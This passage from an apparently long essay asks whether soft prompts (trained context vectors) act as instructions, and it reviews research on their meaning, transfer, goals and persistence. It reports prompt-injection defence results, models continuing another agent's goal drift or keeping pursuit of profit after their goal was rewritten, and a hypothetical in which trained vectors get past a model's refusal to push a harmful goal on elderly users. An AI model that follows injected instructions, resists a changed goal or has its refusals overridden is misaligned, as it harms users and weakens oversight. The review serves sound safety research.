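| Long answers | accurate | detailed, extensive, lengthy | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise, identical | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | accurate | statement, declaration, record | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated | 103% | 32% | 5% |
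| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, unique | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | single | ineffective, unproductive, nonfunctional | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny, little | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Gemma described the answers that went with one word as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", although its training had contained only wrong answers and no description of them. In an earlier informal test, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 on average, and the same request cut Gemini's median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for such words, which look like mistakes but still have the effect.

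Many of the synonyms in the table, however, fit the starting word better than the behaviour. The vectors for flattery and for wrong answers both began as "single", and Gemma produced synonyms like "unique" and "tiny" for them. Hewitt and colleagues count "unrivaled" as a machine-only synonym for flattery. A simpler explanation is that these synonyms came from what remained of "single" in the vector, while the part that training added drove the behaviour. The starting word can't explain "lengthy" or "nonfunctional", so the synonyms probably reflect both the starting word and the training.

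The long descriptions have a different weakness, because Gemini could see the style of Gemma's replies as well as their content. The trained word for overusing "like" seems to have made Gemma overuse "like" in the questionnaire too, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected this. Gemini could then have described the habit whether or not Gemma had any knowledge of it.

Negation is a harder test, since a vector that merely triggers a behaviour should trigger it even when "not" comes before the vector. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a vector for hallucination, a language model's tendency to make things up, using only definitions in which the vector replaced the word, and no examples of the behaviour. They then gave a frozen Llama model 1,000 factual questions under different system prompts.

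| System prompt after "You are a helpful assistant" | Made-up answers | Correct answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not generate (trained vector) | 21.9% | 17.6% | 60.5% |
| Nothing further | 28.7% | 25.1% | 46.2% |
| Generate (trained vector) | 31.2% | 16.5% | 52.3% |
| Do not generate hallucinations | 19.1% | 15.5% | 65.4% |

The first and third prompts differ only in the words "do not", and their rates of made-up answers differ by more than nine points. The negated vector behaved much like the real word. Both mainly made the model decline more often, and neither made it more reliable when it did answer.

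Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, saw a similar pattern with a word trained in a Mistral model to stand for answers suited to young children. Putting "not" in front of the word made an explanation more technical, and "anti-" made it more technical still, though they show this for only one question. The model gave "childlike" and "simple" as synonyms, but when they asked what the word meant, it sometimes invented words such as "Poornessily". The word covered 69.2% of the distance to the training examples when used alone, but only 23.4% when combined with a second word for short answers. Hewitt and colleagues had more success with combinations, especially after training the words in a wider range of sentences.

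A model can even use trained words grammatically. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) trained a singular and a plural form of an invented noun in a small Qwen model. In a handful of test sentences, the model produced the singular after "one" and usually the plural after a larger number.

A trained vector can have at least a rough meaning to a frozen model. An ordinary soft prompt may not, because its training is less demanding. The energy-saving vectors come before the user's text, not inside a sentence, and their training doesn't reward them for working with "not" or fitting a grammatical role.

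### Moving vectors between models

A soft prompt normally works only in the model it was trained with, whereas a written sentence works, more or less, in any model that has learned the language. Two models may both represent "gas" well, but nothing in training makes them use the same numbers for it, so a vector close to "gas" in one could be close to anything in the other. If their embeddings differ in length, the second model can't take the vector as input.

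*Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* moved soft prompts between models whose embeddings all had 768 numbers, and performance was extremely poor. The exceptions were pairs in which one model was trained to imitate the other, probably because the imitator had started from the other's embeddings. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* had some success moving vectors within the Qwen family. They raised a newer model's score by 0.8 points without retraining, compared with 3.9 points in the model they were made for.

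Researchers can also convert soft prompts from one model to another. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, learned a projection between the models' spaces. *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts* (2022) used the two models' word embeddings to build a mapping, much as researchers align the vocabularies of two human languages. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) used a relative space, which locates a vector by its relations to reference points instead of its raw numbers.

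If a soft prompt still works after being mapped from one vocabulary to another, part of its effect must depend on its position among the word vectors. This is compatible with Prompt Waywardness, because a mapping can preserve details of a vector's position that rounding to the nearest word discards.

A soft prompt transfers to other models far more easily once someone has put it into words. The descriptions that Kongsomjit and colleagues got from their translator worked in OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with no loss of performance. But the descriptions from InSPEcT did worse in that model than a generic prompt with no information about the task.

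### Describing an instruction and acting on it

People's inability to read a soft prompt is weak evidence that it means nothing to the model. When the model processes the written sentence about saving energy, it turns the words into keys and values at every layer. A person couldn't read those numbers either, though the sentence they came from plainly has content.

A fluent description is also weak evidence that a trained vector has meaning. Replacing a trained word with its description shows that the two have similar effects, but they could produce those effects in different ways. Ramati and colleagues point to a more direct test that they did not carry out, which is to edit the description, convert it back into a soft prompt and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

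A model that has understood an instruction should be able to discuss it without carrying it out, just as someone who understands the word "whisper" can explain it in a normal voice. The energy-saving model could probably repeat its instruction on request if the written sentence were in its context, but with only the vectors it might deny having any instructions and then suggest putting a lid on the pan to save energy.

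The answer "saving energy" would still be ambiguous, because the vectors make the model likely to mention energy in reply to almost any question. The developer could instead ask which subject the model had been told to avoid. It might well answer "energy" if the vectors only make it likely to mention the subject, but if they convey an instruction, it should answer that it had been told to bring energy up.

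## Goals and values trained into context vectors, and how firmly they hold

The energy-saving vectors are an invented example. Most real soft prompts are trained for a task, such as sorting news stories by topic, where each kind of input has one right kind of output. A style, such as cheerfulness, applies to every topic but only affects how replies sound. The clearest sign of a goal is that the system reaches the same outcome in varied situations, including by methods it wasn't trained on.

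A developer could run such a test on the energy-saving model. Suppose its training conversations contain only advice, about pan lids, insulation and standby power. The developer then connects the model to an office heating system and asks for next week's schedule. If the model lets empty rooms cool down where the frozen model would have heated them, its behaviour tends towards saving energy. If it writes the usual schedule and adds a tip about standby power, training has only made it more likely to talk about saving energy. In a second test, a user promises to leave the lights on all night if the reply mentions energy. A model that tends towards saving energy should leave the subject out of its reply, while one that only tends to talk about it should still bring it up.

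The frozen model would also have to take both tests with a written instruction to save energy, because the trained context vectors' failure would mean little if no instruction could make the model pass. Nobody seems to have tested them this way, but several experiments have done part of it.

### Safety and the user's task

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligner*, trained a single vector for a Llama model with 7 billion weights and let every layer attend to it. The vector and its scaling factors total about 5,000 numbers, compared with 4 million for a LoRA. They trained it on 160,000 examples of safety preferences, using a method that makes preferred replies more probable and rejected ones less so. GPT-4 rated the model about as safe as one with a LoRA. When a user wrote that old people can't learn anything, the model disagreed and praised the wisdom of experience.

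Like LLaMA-Adapter, Aligner keeps attention to its vector separate, so the single vector adds the same shift at every position in a layer. Zhou and colleagues argue that such a small change can't contain knowledge and must affect only what they call form, which for them includes values. On school mathematics, Aligner needed as many trained numbers as a rival method to match its performance. The contrast with its safety results is good evidence that Llama already knew how to give safe replies and needed only a small change to produce them. But the tests covered only the model's written replies to prompts, so they show a style of reply and don't establish whether the model would act to prevent harm.

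In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained something closer to a goal into context vectors. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material the model reads for the user, such as a web page. The researchers placed five trained vectors ahead of the input in four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They planted injections in half of the training examples and trained the vectors so that the frozen model would give the answer it had given without the attack. The user's task changed from one example to the next, so the vectors had to keep the model on whatever task the user had set.

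The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the four models. None of the test injections appeared in training.

| Attack | No defence | Written reminder to ignore instructions in the data | Five trained vectors | Fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to print "Hacked!" | 74.6 | 58.5 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Varied injections in 31,000 texts | 27.0 | 27.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
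| Injected calls to outside tools | 26.6 | 33.3 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Attack text found by gradient search | 95.2 | 97.9 | 48.8 | 28.8 |

The third row matters most here because using tools is very different from the question-and-answer examples in training. The user's task still prevailed there, though less reliably, and always because the model treated instructions in the data as data. The model had learned a priority rule that works in many situations, which is a stronger result than learning a style, but it never had to find a new way to achieve the same outcome.

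Other researchers begin with a written safety prompt and train its embeddings. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) does this with a loss term that helps the model keep telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *The Safety Operator* (2026) rewards a large change in the network's activity on harmful requests and penalises any change on harmless ones. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) trains vectors to reproduce the safety behaviour of guard models, separate networks that screen for harm, and reports better safety and usefulness than LoRA. In all three, the trained behaviour is close to the task of recognising a harmful request and responding safely. A goal of preventing harm would also affect what the model does when declining doesn't help, for example when an agent comes across a dangerous setting that nobody has asked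 about.

Some methods compute new vectors for each input instead of keeping fixed ones. *Sysformer* (2025) uses a trained module to adapt the system prompt's embeddings to each user message. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) optimises the embeddings separately for each input, typically in two steps of gradient descent, and eliminates nearly all the replies that a safety check would flag. In these methods, any lasting tendency towards safety lies in the procedure that computes the vectors.

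### Personality and ways of working

In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) trained a small network that turns five personality scores, such as extraversion and agreeableness, into 64 vectors. The training data included about 46,000 dialogue examples and the items of two personality questionnaires. On two other questionnaires that were new to the model, its answers correlated with the requested scores at 0.97 to 0.99.

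The traits were much weaker in conversation. Two agents with different random profiles talked for ten turns, and three language models judged which agent showed more of a given trait. The judges were right 73% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some mistakes were unavoidable because random profiles can have nearly equal scores. These results are for the full system, which also includes a LoRA that makes the dialogue more natural. On Llama 3 8B, the vectors alone scored 71.3%, barely better than the 69.0% for a text prompt that stated the trait scores.

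This kind of personality is a style rather than a goal, but the gap between questionnaires and conversation also matters for testing goals. A model can learn to describe itself as an extravert far more reliably than it learns to behave like one. Similarly, if a model trained to save energy described that as its goal, the description would be poor evidence of how it would control the heating.

The strongest results on behaviour come from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. For each pair of models from before and after RL, they collected answers from the later model and trained 256 vectors to make the earlier one produce them. They did this in 23 settings, using some pairs for both mathematics and programming. In 22 of them, the vectors recovered at least 90% of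 the improvement from RL.

Six of the settings involved agents that work through a problem in many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software, Qwen3-32B fixed 24.9% without the vectors and 45.65% with them. Its RL-trained counterpart fixed 44.05%. Zhang and colleagues chose the best version of each soft prompt by its score on the same benchmark, which inflates the results slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the improvement.

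Trained vectors can support purposeful behaviour, since an agent that repairs an unfamiliar program has to work out for itself how to do it. But the goal comes from the text of each task, while the vectors supply a way of working. In one mathematics model, they made "But" and "Check" more probable and "So" and "Thus" less probable, which led the model to question a result before moving on. They closed 86.8% of the gap between the model's predictions and those of its RL-trained teacher, whereas a written instruction to question and check every intermediate result closed 2.1%.

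*SoftSkill* (2026) and *Robust Soft Skill Adaptation via Behavioral Localization in Tool-Using Agents* (2026) train vectors to replace a written skill, a document that explains how to do a family of tasks. The second also keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones where the skill isn't needed. Here too, the vectors contain a method for pursuing an aim that the user provides.

### How attention to the vectors fades

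In a long conversation, the vectors have to compete with more and more text. For a text of $n$ tokens with an average raw weight of $\bar{w}$, the prefix share derived earlier becomes

$$\lambda = \frac{Z_P}{Z_P + n\bar{w}}$$

With $Z_P = 4$ and $\bar{w} = 1$, the share is 0.5 after 4 tokens, 0.1 after 36 and 0.01 after 396. Once the text is long, doubling its length roughly halves the share.

High-scoring prefix keys can offset this, because a raw weight is the exponential of a match score. Adding 4.6 to each prefix score multiplies $Z_P$ by about 99, which brings the share at 396 tokens back to 0.5. Each further tenfold increase in length requires adding another 2.3 to each score. But in a text of four tokens, the same keys would take 99% of the attention, leaving the user's words almost no influence within that head.

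Some keys in language models score highly for almost any query. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes these attention sinks, usually the first tokens of a text, which absorb attention when nothing else matches well. In a model with ordinary fine-tuning, only 13.5% of the attention on a 4,096-token sample went to the content of the context. Vectors placed at the front might attract attention in the same way, and Chen and colleagues put theirs even before the beginning-of-text token. Their vectors were also more than a hundred times as large as ordinary embeddings, but size alone doesn't produce a high score, because Llama models rescale each vector before computing its key.

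Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LaPA²*, measured the fading in GPT-2 and found that attention to the prefix fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the length of the text, as the formula predicts. The effect on the writing was much less regular. With a plain trained prefix of 20 positions, a classifier found the intended topic in 70.8% of 64-token texts and 70.3% of 512-token texts. With Air-Decoding, which amplifies the prefix's effect, the figure fell from 96.2% to 81.2%. Prefixes written in words, such as "Very positive:", also faded.

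The plain prefix probably kept its effect because the generated text began to produce the same effect. After a paragraph about football, a model is likely to write more about football with or without a prefix. Similarly, if a model with vectors trained to promote saving energy has already mentioned the gas bill three times, the transcript and the vectors both steer it toward saving energy.

Yang and colleagues counteract the fading by adding $\alpha \ln(l/l_{\text{pre}})$ to each prefix score, where $l$ is the total length, $l_{\text{pre}}$ is the prefix length and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If every position scored equally, a 20-position prefix would get 5% of the attention at a total length of 400. With $\alpha = 1/2$, it would get 19%. In their experiments, the correction raised Air-Decoding's accuracy at 512 tokens only from 81.2% to 84.1%, so lost attention may not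 be the whole cause of the decline.

A text of 512 tokens is short for a modern model, and *PrefixMemory-Tuning* predicts that prefixes will lose much of their power as models reason at greater length. The results of Zhang and colleagues count against this. Their models could write up to about 32,000 tokens in answer to a mathematics problem, and at that length 256 vectors with average scores would get about 0.8% of the attention. Yet most of the vectors' effect came from the reply's tokens attending to them directly, since 80% of the improvement remained when Zhang and colleagues let only those tokens attend to the vectors, though they measured this on the first 4,096 tokens. Either the vectors score well above average or a small share of the attention is enough.

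A direct test would put 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the energy-saving vectors and the question about lentils, then record the prefix share and the reply. The filler should never mention energy, because that text could itself prompt an energy-saving reply.

### How long written goals last

Recent agents hold well to written goals, as long as the history in their context doesn't contradict them. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to tell models to maximise profit in a simulated investment fund, while messages during the simulation pressed them to invest in greener companies. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, showed almost no drift.

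They then gave the other models a 30-step history in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had held firm before, continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal. The system prompt was the same and the histories were of similar length, so dilution is an unlikely explanation. The models seem to have imitated the behavior in the history. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist better.

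Agents can also abandon a goal by losing count. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a required number of valid items, and the agents often stopped too soon. On one kind of task, a separate program that tracked their progress raised the success rate to between 69% and 78%. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that researchers have no general criterion for goal drift yet, so results like these are hard to compare across environments.

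No comparable experiment has tested an agent whose goal was trained into context vectors. The trading simulation would suit one well. A researcher could train vectors on profitable episodes, remove the goal from the system prompt, and give the model GPT-4o-mini's history. Training a goal into vectors does not by itself protect it from a misleading history, since the model processes both through the same attention.

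### When the text contradicts the vectors

The vectors of Chen and colleagues usually prevail over contradicting text, partly because they support a written instruction from the user and were trained on thousands of such conflicts. An attacker who knew the vectors and searched for the best string of tokens to override them still succeeded nearly half the time.

*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) tests a different kind of conflict. It stress-tests the model's judgement by putting learned vectors before a logic problem and the instruction for answering it. Ordinary phrases sometimes changed individual answers, but only the learned vectors had an effect that carried over to other problems. The vectors can therefore disturb a judgement that should depend only on the text. The test doesn't involve a user telling the model to stop.

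Even when both instructions are written, models differ in which one they follow. When Menon and colleagues put the profit goal in the system prompt and then added a user message asking for low emissions instead, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini obeyed the system prompt in every run. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly obeyed the user.

In the missing experiment, a researcher would tell the energy-saving model, in several wordings, not to mention energy, much as Maiya and colleagues told their models to drop a persona. The result would depend heavily on the training data. If no user objects in any training conversation, the loss does not measure how the model responds to an objection. Adding five hundred conversations in which the assistant stops mentioning energy when a user objects would probably make the vectors easy to override, while adding five hundred in which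 it continues would probably make them hard to override. To find out how firmly the vectors hold by default, the researcher would have to leave objections out of training and compare the vectors with a written instruction that steers ordinary conversations equally well.

### What remains after removal

Removing the vectors restores the frozen model exactly, so *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a survey of adaptation methods, rates soft prompts as reversible. When several soft prompts are used together, removing one can also change performance on a skill that another was trained for. Zhang and colleagues placed four in the same context, for mathematics, programming, science and following instructions. Removing the instruction-following prompt lowered the instruction-following score by 12.9 points, as expected, but removing the mathematics prompt raised the programming score by 1.9 points.

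Deleting the vectors partway through a conversation can leave some of their influence in place. A server normally stores the keys and values of text it has already processed. If it keeps that store, it keeps the keys and values for the user's question, which the network computed while the vectors were present. Zhang and colleagues tested nearly this situation by letting the question's tokens attend to the vectors but hiding the vectors from the reply, and a third of the improvement remained. To remove the influence completely, the server has to process the conversation again from the beginning without the vectors.

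Even then, the earlier replies remain as text. An experiment by Menon and colleagues suggests that this matters for written goals. They let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original system prompt so that the goal was low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Messages in this phase also pressed every model towards profit, but Qwen and the standard Claude had withstood pressure towards greener investments in the first test, so their history probably played a part. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5 in most runs when it could reason before acting.

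A trained goal could outlast its vectors in the same way. After fifteen replies that end with the gas bill, the frozen model might write a sixteenth without the vectors. To test this, a researcher could remove the vectors, have the server process the transcript again, and count how often the next replies mention energy. The researcher would also have the same frozen model continue a transcript in which a person wrote fifteen similar replies. If energy comes up equally often after both transcripts, the lingering goal comes from the visible text and not from anything peculiar to the vectors.

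## The case for calling it an instruction

If a developer deletes the energy-saving vectors and starts a new conversation, the frozen model behaves as it did before, just as it would after losing a system prompt. That suggests a short argument for calling the vectors an instruction:

1. Whatever sits in the context and affects a model's behaviour without changing its weights is an instruction.
2. Trained context vectors sit in the context and affect the model's behaviour without changing its weights.
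3. So trained context vectors are an instruction.

The first premise is false. The second is true under the usual division between a network and its input, though the algebra allows other divisions.

### Effects that aren't instructions

If the developer puts twenty vectors of random numbers in front of the question about lentils, the reply will probably change, perhaps into nonsense, because a prefix always takes some of the attention. The random numbers fit the first premise, yet nobody has told the model to do anything. Similarly, if the user pastes in a football report, the model becomes more likely to mention football, though nobody has told it to. If all of this counts as instruction, then so does everything in the context, and calling the trained vectors an instruction is not very informative.

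A defender could narrow the premise to things that somebody puts in the context on purpose to change what the model does. But a nurse who gives a patient a sedative also changes the patient's behaviour on purpose, and only for a while, without telling the patient to sleep. Perhaps the sedative is a poor comparison because it bypasses the senses, whereas the vectors enter the network where words do. But suppose a shop's screen shows the word "lemonade" too briefly for anyone to notice, and customers buy more lemonade. Somebody chose the word, and it reached the customers through their eyes, but they received no instruction because none of them knew that anybody wanted anything from them.

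Grice's *Meaning* (1957) argues against theories that define meaning by its effects. On one such theory, a sign means something if people have a conditioned tendency to react to it in a certain way. Grice's counterexample is a man putting on a tail coat. People who see him do it have learned to conclude that he is going to a dance, but putting on the coat isn't a way of saying so. The theory can exclude the coat by requiring that the conditioning come from the sign's use in communication, but then it relies on the idea it was meant to explain.

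The argument from position has the same problem if its defender adds that the vectors work through what the model learned from language. Random vectors also pass through weights trained on language. To exclude them, the defender has to explain what it means for something to work *as* language.

### What an order involves

Grice's own answer is that a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends it to affect an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. He imagines wanting a greedy man to leave the room. Throwing a pound note out of the window might work, but it means nothing, because the man would chase the money whether or not he saw the plan. Pointing to the door means something, because it works by letting the man see that he is supposed to go. Even a little push can count if it works that way. Grice similarly contrasts a policeman who stops a car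 by standing in front of it with one who waves it down.

For Grice, recognising the intention must be, in some sense, "a reason and not merely a cause", and the effect must be something the audience can control. He imagines a man who blushes whenever he recognises a special grunt and the wish behind it. The grunt still means nothing, because the man can't help blushing.

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle classes orders as "directives", his term for any attempt by a speaker to get a hearer to do something, from a polite invitation to a command. The content of a directive is always that the hearer will do some future act. The speaker also expresses a wish that the hearer do it, even if the speaker has no such wish.

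Directives also differ from descriptions in that the world is supposed to match them. Searle borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. They leave with identical lists. If the man has bought pork chops instead of bacon, the detective can correct his list by crossing out "bacon". The shopper can't correct his mistake that way, because his purchases were supposed to match the list.

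In a 1982 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the analysis of recognised intentions to commands. The essay's Spanish translation, *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad* (Hart, 1997), compares saying "Boo" to make someone jump with asking them to jump. Both are supposed to produce a jump, but only the request is supposed to work by being understood. A command goes further, because its recipient is supposed to act on it without first weighing up the act, or, as Thomas Hobbes put it, "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it".

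Hart also calls commands content-independent, because the same person can command quite different things and each time intend the command itself to be the reason for doing them. Adams's *In Defense of Content-Independence* gives the example of a parent who tells a child to go to bed. If the parent says "Eat your peas" instead, the child still has a reason to obey. If a stranger tells the child to go to bed, the child has no such reason, because the reason depends on who gives the command.

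In *Authority, Law and Morality* (1985), the philosopher Joseph Raz set out two further requirements that the law has to meet to claim authority. As Leiter summarises them in *On Raz's Claim that an Authoritative Directive Must be Someone's View* (2010), a directive has to express somebody's view about what its recipients ought to do, and the recipients have to be able to understand it without going back to the reasons behind it. A judge's order would be no use to two neighbours if they had to work out for themselves what would be fair to find out what the judge had ordered.

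Taken together, these accounts suggest four conditions for an instruction:

- **An issuer.** Somebody wants the recipient to do something and puts the message forward for that purpose.
- **Statable content.** There is an answer to the question of what the message requires, and the message itself is enough to settle it.
- **Uptake.** The recipient acts at least partly because it recognises what the issuer wants.
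- **The possibility of refusal.** The recipient could recognise what the issuer wants and still not do it.

Some philosophers set a stricter standard for instructions. According to *The Nature of Authority*, only personal beings can issue authoritative directives or be subject to them. If a language model isn't a person, neither the written system prompt nor the vectors meet this standard. But the standard doesn't explain why developers find it so natural to call a system prompt an instruction and so awkward to call a file of numbers one. A looser standard is more useful here. It requires only that the model's behaviour depend on the right things, whatever the model may or may not experience, so it allows a comparison between the vectors and the sentence.

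### The four conditions and the energy-saving model

The developer is an issuer of a sort, since they want the model to steer conversations toward saving energy and put the vectors in the context for that reason. Nobody needs to have had the vectors' actual numbers in mind. Grice says that a red traffic light means that traffic is to stop, although it would be odd to say that anyone in particular means this by it, and he accepts a looser reference to people's intentions. Hart likewise warns against modelling legislation on one person's command, since a law can result from readings, votes and certificates.

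But the vectors don't express the developer's wish the way a written instruction does. An imperative sentence expresses a wish no matter who wrote it or what they really wanted. Someone looking at the vectors would have to know about the developer to know that there was any wish at all.

Content is harder to establish. The developer can easily say what the vectors are for, but that might be a fact about the developer rather than the vectors. Searle's two lists help to separate these. If the written sentence is in the context and the model talks about lentils without mentioning energy, the sentence is enough to show that the reply is wrong. If the vectors are in the context and the model gives the same reply, the vectors don't show whether they or the reply is at fault. The developer would have to check the reply against the training conversations or a plan written down somewhere else. During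 training, the vectors are in the position of the detective's list, because training adjusts them whenever the model's predictions differ from the example replies.

Adams's distinction between a command and its content points to another difference between the sentence and the vectors. A developer can change "energy" to "water" and keep almost all of the sentence. The vectors may have a part that corresponds to "energy", but nobody knows which numbers make it up, so the developer would normally train twenty new vectors. Researchers can sometimes extract a description of a soft prompt's task, but that doesn't show that the description is exact enough to settle a disputed case.

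Uptake requires the model to respond to the message as something that somebody wants. For text, part of the evidence is whether the same words have less effect when they come from the wrong source. Companies train chatbots to follow a system prompt and to treat an order inside a web page as part of the page. Prompt injections show that this training is imperfect. To the extent that it works, position helps a model tell who is speaking, as a parent's voice does for a child, though it doesn't turn whatever occupies it into an instruction.

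Nobody seems to have tried the corresponding test on trained context vectors. A researcher could move the energy-saving vectors from the front of the context into a recipe that the user asks the model to translate into French. If the written sentence were in the same place, the model should translate it along with the recipe. If the vectors still turn the conversation to gas bills, they work less like an instruction and more like a direct influence on the model's behaviour. The researcher would also have to test the vectors at the same position without the recipe, in case they work only at the front.

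There is no strong reason to expect either result. Training selects vectors for raising the probability of the example replies, whether or not the model recognizes them as an instruction. But vectors that work through such recognition might be the easiest to find. The frozen model can already turn "bring the conversation round to saving energy" into the right kind of reply, and gradient descent might well produce vectors that start the same process partway through. The vectors would then affect the model in many of the same ways as the sentence, even though nobody addressed them to it.

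The vectors least resemble an instruction when it comes to refusal. Refusing an order is different from failing to carry it out. *Legal Obligation and Authority* similarly notes that the law makes some acts non-optional without physically compelling anyone, since people can break the law and often calculate whether to. Hart also treats it as normal that the recipient of a command may reject it, and he thinks that threats exist largely for that case. So when a user's objection outweighs the vectors and the model stops mentioning energy, this isn't yet a refusal, because a stronger influence can overcome a weaker one without any refusal.

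A developer might have a worse goal, such as persuading elderly users to turn off their heating in winter. If the developer wrote this in the system prompt, the frozen model might well refuse, because its makers trained it to turn down harmful requests. The developer could instead train vectors on conversations in which the assistant does as the developer wants. At first the model would probably still favour a refusal. But that raises the loss on the compliant replies, so training adjusts the vectors to reduce the tendency to refuse, as it would for any other error.

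A person can also choose words that are hard to refuse, but a persuasive speaker usually offers reasons, which the listener can judge to be bad. Vectors can get past a refusal without giving the model any reasons, and its compliance may be closer to the involuntary blush that follows Grice's grunt. A developer could train the vectors differently by including conversations in which the model recognises the goal and sets it aside, for example when a user has a newborn baby in a cold room. The model would then make exceptions, though at least at first only those the developer chose.

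### Leaving the wording to a clerk

The best defence of the word "instruction" is that the vectors can be one even though nobody wrote them. If a minister decides that landlords must insulate their lofts and a clerk drafts the regulation, it is still the minister's order, even if the minister couldn't have written a line of it. On this view, the developer decides what the model is to do, gradient descent produces the vectors, and the developer issues the instruction by putting them in the context slot. Li and Liang describe their method similarly. Since searching over real words is hard, they write, "we can optimize the instruction as continuous word embeddings".

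This defence answers the complaint about authorship and explains why the developer is responsible for what the vectors do, as a minister is responsible for a regulation drafted by a clerk. But the defence depends on the clerk knowing what the minister wants. A clerk who notices that the draft would also cover garden sheds can ask the minister about it. Gradient descent only lowers the loss, which can be low for reasons nobody intended.

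Suppose the developer trains the vectors on 5,000 conversations. In 4,900 of them, the advice that saves energy also saves the user money. In the other 100 the two come apart, for instance because the user's rent includes heating. Vectors that steer towards saving money would do just as well as the intended ones on the 4,900. If their loss on the remaining 100 is higher by 0.5, their average loss over the whole set is higher by only

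$$\frac{100}{5{,}000} \times 0.5 = 0.01$$

The developer could easily attribute a difference of that size to chance in training. But with the two sets of vectors, the model would give opposite advice to a tenant whose landlord pays for the electricity and who can choose between a cheap old heater and an expensive efficient one.

More data helps only up to a point. Yu and colleagues prove, for text prompts, that with enough training examples, good performance on them carries over to new examples from the same source, and that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. But if only one conversation in fifty separates energy from money in the training data, the same is true of new conversations from that source, so a prompt can do well on both and still have the wrong goal.

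The defender can reply that the developer chose the loss and the conversations, so the result still expresses somebody's view. An argument in legal philosophy has the same form. Hart allowed that a norm can be law because it meets a moral standard, as long as officials accept that standard as a test of law. Raz's requirement that a directive express somebody's view seems to exclude this, since a norm could meet the standard without anybody having thought of it. Lisa Christensen Gee, a law student in Leiter's class, pointed out that the officials do have a view, which is that the moral standard ought to decide. Leiter agrees that the standard itself expresses their view, but the particular norms that meet it may still express no one's view about what anybody ought to do.

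The developer is in the position of those officials. Anyone can state the developer's view, which is "Use whichever vectors make these replies most probable." But that is a rule for choosing vectors, and the training program carried it out. It doesn't follow that the vectors convey an order to the model.

The clerk's draft becomes the minister's order because the minister, or somebody the minister trusts, can read it and adopt it. The closest a developer can come to this is to test the vectors on a few hundred conversations and decide to release them. That is enough to make the developer responsible, but it falls short of reading. Someone who reads the draft regulation can see that it covers sheds before anyone with a shed complains, while a tester has to think of asking about a tenant whose rent includes heating to find out how the model handles that case.

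### Text that a search has found

Prompts made by automatic search show that neither the vectors' lack of words nor their lack of a human author can explain on its own why they might fall short of being instructions.

AutoPrompt, as Li and Liang describe it, searches for a string of trigger words and adds it to every input to get a model to judge the sentiment of a text or state a fact. The strings consist of ordinary tokens but rarely make sense to a person. For example, Patel and colleagues used a similar search and found the prompt "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" for film reviews. This prompt was made in much the same way as a soft prompt, since a program kept whatever lowered the loss or raised the score. It also compares with a soft prompt equally on the four conditions, although anyone can type it.

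Yu and colleagues show how easily the two ideas of a text prompt run together. They introduce text prompts as instructions that people can read. Their formal definition, however, counts any string of tokens $P$ as a prompt for a task $S$ if it brings the model's loss low enough:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{F},\, P \oplus S) \le \alpha$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the frozen model, $P \oplus S$ is the set of examples with $P$ in front of each question, and $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable loss. The condition doesn't depend on what $P$ means, so "Say whether this review is positive" and the string about widgets are equally good prompts if they give the same loss.

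They also prove that deciding whether such a string exists, within a reasonable length, is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer can be checked quickly but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ strings of five tokens, while checking one string only requires running the model on the examples and measuring the loss. A developer can therefore approve a string, or a set of vectors, based on its score alone.

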